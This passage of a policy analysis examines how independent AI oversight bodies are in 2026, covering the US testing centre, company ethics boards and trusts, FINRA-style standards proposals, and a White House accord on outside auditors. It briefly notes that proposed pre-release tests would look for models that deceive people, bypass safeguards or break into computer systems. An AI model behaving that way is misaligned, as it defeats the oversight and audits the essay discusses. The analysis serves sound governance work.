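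A tester's past employer is a legitimate concern. Burns's professional profile showed that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, and he would have evaluated its models and its competitors'. But an ordinary conflict rule would apply to former employees of every developer, and might require only recusal or a waiting period. The reported objection was to one company, with which the administration was already on bad terms. Fortune (2026) suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have added to the hostility. One of them was Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, who joined the company after stepping down in early 2025.

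Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, so he had no obvious tie to a frontier developer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was filling in.

The White House has taken more control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted there fear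 that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

ABC News also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. But NIST lists guidance on handling incidents under the centre's new name, and a mid-August item on a Chinese model. If the centre still publishes results on Chinese models but withholds those on American ones, outsiders won't be able to check whether its closeness to industry or to the White House affects its work.

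The UK AI Security Institute has some of the same weaknesses. It sits inside a government department, ministers can change its leaders and its mission, and developers give it access voluntarily. But its budget is about eight times CAISSI's allocation of $10 million a year, which at 2021 salaries would pay for about five AI researchers from the best-paid 1% in industry. The British institute has kept publishing, including a report in December 2025 on trends across the models it had tested.

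The UK also treats experience at a developer as a qualification. The institute's senior staff have included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the institute's predecessor, a task force, in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that build foundation models. Selling such stakes addresses financial conflicts of interest directly, and lets the institute hire people who know how the models work. It does less about friendships with former colleagues, or about staff who hope to return to a developer for better pay.

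### Advice on choosing an ethics board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that a special formation committee is often better placed than a company's directors to choose the board's first members, because the choice takes time and expertise. They think the board will be more independent if it then picks its own new members. They also think that removing a member should require both a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should be removed over the substance of a decision. SB 1047's board would not have met this standard, because its members could have been removed at will.

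Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and members from varied backgrounds who may spot different risks. Senior people help most on a board that only advises, since executives are more likely to listen to them, though junior people often do the work. Members who meet a few times a year can comment on a policy but don't have time to assess a model properly before release, and few qualified people are free to work full-time. The boards they list had between eight and 22 members, and they warn that one member's conflict of interest does more damage on a small board.

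The advice rests on reasoning and a handful of cases, since nobody has compared company boards systematically. The article also omits a drawback of letting a board choose its own members, which is that people tend to pick colleagues who think as they do. Still, the cases support the emphasis on first appointments. In 2019 Google named an eight-member outside council on AI that included two contentious figures. Employees petitioned against them, another member resigned, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

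Schuett and colleagues found only one company, Meta, that lets an ethics board make binding decisions. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. This puts some distance between the members and Meta's managers, although Meta appoints the trustees. An outside board without such a contract can still publish its objections, or its members can resign.

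### Axon, Anthropic and OpenAI

The best-documented use of resignation was at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon's directors appointed the first members of its advisory AI ethics board, and the company paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings. The board had an early success in 2019, when it advised against putting face recognition in body cameras and Axon agreed.

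In spring 2022 Axon's board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. In June, days after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, without having submitted the plan to the board for review. Nine members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. Schuett and colleagues write that nine of 11 members resigned, but the 8–4 vote means that the board had at least 12 members that spring.

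The resignations probably helped to stop the drones, but members can resign only once. Axon then set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the first board had advised against six years earlier.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has formal power over the company, which it uses mostly through the directors it elects. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public share sale. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also block company decisions. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. They hold no equity and are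 independent of managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026).

In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
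| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard |

The S-1 lists AI safety among the trust's intended areas of expertise, but none of the four current members is known mainly for work on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. The current members may be good at judging whether executives are reasoning carefully, but they would need someone else to assess whether a model's test results are sound.

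The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A ban on owning shares doesn't stop a trustee from hoping for a job at the company. There is no evidence that this possibility affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove the doubt.

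A vacancy on the company's own board matters more. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) lists seven board seats as of 7 October. The trust fills four of them, but one of the four was vacant. The other three belonged to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. The trust's appointees therefore had three of six votes and would have a majority only once the trust filled the vacant seat. Until then, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break any tie.

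The trust's protection from shareholders is also hard to judge, because its founding agreement isn't public. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. After the share sale, a company controlled by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders will have little say over either group of directors. This arrangement may shield the trust from investors who want faster releases, but it gives more power to the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check.

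OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, since it can halt the release of a model. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman, the chief executive, as a member, and removed him that September. At the end of 2025 its four members were Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon, who chaired it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

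All four committee members were directors of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee's chair would not sit on the board of the business, but could attend its meetings and see its information. The other three sat on both boards. Directors of the business must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. These terms give the committee better access than most outside boards have, and give the two attorneys general a reason to check that the company keeps to them.

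Its members were independent mainly in the sense that they didn't work for OpenAI. D'Angelo's company sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals, so a delayed release could affect his business. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models. Such ties might count as a "material business relationship," which FINRA's rule prohibits. Outsiders also can't tell how the committee has used its power. Citing confidentiality, Kolter has declined to say whether it has ever stopped or delayed a release.

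A committee also needs a standard for deciding whether to stop a release, and the companies' published policies often don't provide one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores measure written commitments, so a developer's actual practice could be better or worse.

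## AI standards bodies and outside auditors proposed in 2026

In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its strongest models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with officials who had no set procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Executives, officials and academics proposed several permanent bodies to replace these improvised deals, and in September six companies signed an accord committing them to outside audits.

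### Hassabis's industry-funded body

The plan that drew the widest support came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposed a US standards body like FINRA, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful.

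The body would first choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released it openly. Developers would volunteer these models for review "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or bypasses its safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

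Hassabis's wording, "up to 30 days", sets only a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model the day before release. Kahn gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by what date, so the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies liked. Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory ones, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

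Testing before release would also miss the stronger models that developers keep for internal use.

In his essay, Hassabis proposed a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he did not specify the number of seats or who would appoint the members. In an interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community.

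Companies could hold four seats on a nine-member board and still leave independent members with a majority. Under the assumptions of the nine-member example, company members always approve and rejection takes five votes, so all five independent members would have to recognise an unsafe model for the board to reject it. The chance of that is 8% if each is right 60% of the time (0.6⁵) and 33% if each is right 80% of the time (0.8⁵), compared with 23% and 66% when companies hold three seats. Real company members might vote differently on individual models, since a Google employee has little reason to approve an unsafe model from OpenAI. Their interests would be closer when the board decided how hard the tests should be for everyone.

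The Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is good evidence of expertise but not of independence. John Hennessy, who shared the 2017 award, became chairman of Google's parent company in 2018. Hassabis doesn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether someone like Hennessy could take one of the independent seats under his plan.

The open-source seat could be useful because open-source developers and companies that sell access to their models have opposing interests in how much testing should happen before release. A company can withdraw access after a bad test result, but a developer can't withdraw a model already published for anyone to download. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a decision-maker learns more from experts who disagree in this way. The two groups may well agree, however, on whether the tests should be strict.

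Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial industry funding to attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. He doesn't say whether companies would pay a compulsory levy or make contributions they could withhold. Listed companies must keep paying the audit regulator even if they dislike an inspection, but a body that relied on annual donations from Google would lack that protection.

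The developers would help write the body's first tests as well as contribute to its budget. Hassabis wants the body to create its own secret tests eventually, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them.

### The administration's plan

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they might have wanted stricter tests than the developers did. In July it was still unclear what tests the regulator would run, how the government would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

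As Kahn explains, the SEC was a natural choice because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that authority concerns the securities business, so compulsory tests for AI models would probably have needed a new law.

The plan went to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, for review. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026). The plan may have changed by mid-September, when the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis described the Treasury's proposal as a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official. That would give the Treasury secretary the role that a five-seat commission has over FINRA.

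### The companies' own body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then continued without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The companies tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

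The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers are still undefined and that the working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. The three founding companies would therefore control the first appointments. Schuett and colleagues consider these appointments so important that they recommend a separate committee to make them.

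FINRA can punish brokerage firms because the law requires most of them to belong to it and the SEC backs its decisions. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the authority has no such legal backing. The three companies could bind themselves by contract, but they couldn't make a rival submit a model. The authority would therefore have the least power over developers unwilling to cooperate.

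Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in weakening them, but Stigler described the same danger. If customers or insurers came to expect the authority's approval, the three companies would set the conditions for entering their own market.

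Competition law could limit this. North Carolina's dental board lost its antitrust immunity because the state did not supervise it, and a private body with no government supervisor would have an even weaker claim to immunity. According to Austin, the companies call antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety.

The table compares the three FINRA-style plans. "Open" marks a point that the published plan, or press reports of it, leave unsettled.

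| | Hassabis's plan | Administration's plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the board | Open | Open | Open |
| Seats for AI companies | Fewer than half, number open | Open | Open |
| What counts as independent | Open | Open | Open |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Open | The companies |
| Access to models | Voluntary before release, compulsory later | Open | Open |
| What it can compel | Nothing at first, later a passed test for US deployment | Open | Open |

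### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei had also called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block an unsafe model from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts this with Hassabis's plan and with one from Altman, who wants a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. All three agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release, but they disagree mainly over whether the government should have the final say.

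The Federal Aviation Administration has a single administrator, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. An AI agency built the same way would have no board seats for companies to fill. Congress could also give the agency's inspectors a legal right to see test results, and most existing AI bodies are weakened by the lack of that right. But one appointing authority would control the whole agency.

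In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) mainly objects that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since *Trump v. Slaughter*. He finds this flaw in both Senator John Thune's plan for an office that could block a model's release and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a new cabinet agency. A few days before the article appeared, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

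The White House reportedly had a part in removing Collin Burns from the government's AI testing centre, which gives this objection some weight. But an industry body under the SEC would be only slightly more independent of the president. The president can probably now dismiss the SEC's members too, and they appoint and remove the members of the audit regulator.

A private body also can't easily get power over the market without a government supervisor. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A standards body that barred models from the US market would face the same question. It probably couldn't have both the government's power to stop a release and real independence from the government.

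Even the companies' authority would depend on political goodwill. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, revealed an investigation into several leading AI companies the day after they signed the White House accord, and days later he joined the task force that manages the government's relations with them. As Austin argues, the administration can approve coordination it likes and threaten the companies with an antitrust case if they coordinate a slowdown it opposes.

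### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four layers of checks, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company creates internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team makes sure that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that problems get fixed.

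The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the text leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later.

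An auditor may check whether controls operate as intended without checking whether they are good enough. A company could therefore pass by promising very little and doing exactly that. This matters in practice because even the best of the published safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed earned only about a third of the possible score.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according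 to Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

The order of these dates could leave an auditor who starts on 31 December without a minimum standard to check against for a month, and the company under audit will write that standard. The board committee could meet on 31 January and review compliance without any findings from the auditor. To make good use of the dates, the companies could ask the auditor to comment on the draft standards before anyone adopts them, but the accord doesn't require this.

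The White House also says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which is broader than the accord's check on controls. A contract between the company and the auditor will presumably settle which of these the auditor does, how much of the model it can see, and who can read its report.

The definition of "independent" matters most for the board committee. OpenAI already has a safety committee of directors who don't work for the company. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can decide who the directors are, so committee members with no job or contract at the company might meet a normal definition of independence and still depend on him for their seats.

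### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor's usual conflict of interest is that the company it audits pays it and can replace it the next year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. The pressure could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that annoys one of the accord's six signatories risks losing a sixth of the companies that have promised to hire an auditor. But if only two or three firms can do the work, a developer that wants a more lenient auditor will have few to choose from.

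A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the payment arrangement can matter. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors to those factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These changes made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

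The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Also, anyone with the right instrument can repeat a measurement of smoke, but AI evaluators can't check one another's work so easily because the tests become outdated quickly and the models keep changing. The six companies could still pay into a central fund and let an outsider randomly assign auditors to them, but the accord leaves the hiring to each company.

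Ownership can also tie an auditor to a developer. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill dated 2 June, contains a definition that covers companies connected through an intermediary, including those under common control. An independence rule based on such a definition would cover an auditor with the same parent company as the developer, but not one that earned most of its income from that developer. Discussion drafts have no legal force, and their wording often changes before a member of Congress introduces them.

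States can also decide who may inspect. Gadinis writes that California "registered the inspectors" in September, but he asks what standard they are supposed to apply. The state requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. If an inspector can check only whether a company followed its own framework, California will have the same problem as the accord.

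*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate for a certain type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A related idea is independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to check developers' safety practices.

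Competition among private regulators would reduce the influence of any one industry-run body, and these regulators could pay the salaries that skilled testers command. But companies would have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator. A government could stop this by revoking regulators' licences if it could measure their results well. It can't do so for rare catastrophes, because a bad regulator and a good one may both have perfect records until one happens.

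### An overseer for the auditors

Audit overseers inspect auditors rather than the companies those auditors examine. An overseer for AI could keep a register of qualified auditors, set rules on the fees they charge developers and the other work they do for them, repeat a sample of their tests, and remove auditors who did badly from the register. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does most of this for financial audits.

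The companies' planned authority would take on part of this job by certifying auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then fund the body that decides who is qualified to audit them. That would let the audited companies choose who could audit them, which is harder to defend than auditors regulating themselves, as they did before Congress created the accounting board.

An outside overseer would avoid that conflict but would need some of the same scarce staff. Gadinis writes that METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models from four developers at once for a month in spring 2026. If a few groups like METR do most of the audits, people who can check their work will probably come from another evaluator or a developer. The overseer might do better to employ a small permanent staff and focus on whether auditors had enough access and time, which is easier to judge than whether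 they interpreted a difficult result correctly.

### Separating the standards from the tests

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, proposes dividing a frontier AI body's work into three parts with separate structures and funding. One organisation would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it could take no money from AI companies. Another would build shared testing equipment and software, which the companies could pay for through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. The third part would be evaluating the models.

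This is a good answer to part of Hassabis's argument for industry money. Large-scale testing needs expensive computing power, but writing a specification mostly needs people, so a government or foundation could afford it. It also makes it harder for companies to draft thresholds that suit their own products.

Under this division, whoever builds the testing equipment could still influence the standards without writing them. The builders decide what is easy to measure, and people who write standards will tend to choose things that somebody can measure. If an industry-funded group built excellent tests for hacking and none for manipulation, the standards would likely focus on hacking. The specification writers could reduce the problem by publishing a list of tests they need and reporting which ones nobody has built.

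Gadinis proposes a different split, in which an independent board writes the standards and a corps of auditors verifies that companies follow them. His model is accounting, where professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century as what he calls a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. From 2001 its board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over the appointment of the foundation's trustees, who choose the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

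This design limits any one president's influence, because regulators from several countries share the veto. It also suggests how the companies' Standards Authority for Frontier AI might one day become more independent. But the accountants' body lasted 28 years and changed only when a powerful regulator refused to accept its work. No regulator can currently put that pressure on the Standards Authority. Independent standards didn't make auditors independent either. The United States had had an independent accounting standards board for decades when Enron's auditors approved the company's accounts.

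Measurement is also easier in accounting than in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations lists it among the unsolved problems of any AI body, because models soon outgrow benchmarks and a certified system may change the following week.

### Funding, speed and missing seats

FINRA's critics expect an AI version to favour the companies that pay for it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting brokerage firms ahead of investors, and that a former head of its enforcement department said its fines were too low. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label in the first year it could, though at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it may benefit from criticism of FINRA, but its count uses public records that FINRA could dispute.

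Supporters mostly reply that the alternatives are slower and less competent. In July, Hassabis wanted a body working before the end of the year, with tests it might update every quarter. An agency would need Congress to pass a law, and would then need time to hire people from companies that pay several times as much. Gadinis adds that companies often develop safety procedures before governments do, and that the EU's AI Act largely copied those procedures. Speed is a better reason to let a company-funded body run tests soon than to let it keep control of the standards. Hassabis's plan at least expects the arrangement to change, although it sets no date.

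National security complicates the choice of members for any of these boards. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be an obvious target for spies. Some of its findings would also be secret. Members might therefore need security clearances, which would favour former officials and people from defence contractors over consumer advocates or academics from abroad, whatever the seat formula was meant to achieve.

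None of the FINRA-style plans reserves a seat for workers, consumers or people whom AI systems have harmed. Hassabis writes that technologists shouldn't settle the larger economic and philosophical questions alone, but he puts those questions outside the standards body. In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, though such support doesn't determine how many failed tests a board should allow. Austin wants any future arrangement to be representative, transparent and accountable.

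Public members would probably add little to the design of a test for biological weapons. The case for including them is stronger when the body decides what to test for, since the Council on Foreign Relations expects the public to distrust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs and privacy. Public members may also be useful on rules about which companies can enter the market. The studies of medical boards were more favourable to public members on entry rules than on discipline, and a standards body funded by three large developers would have the same incentive as a medical board to keep newcomers out.
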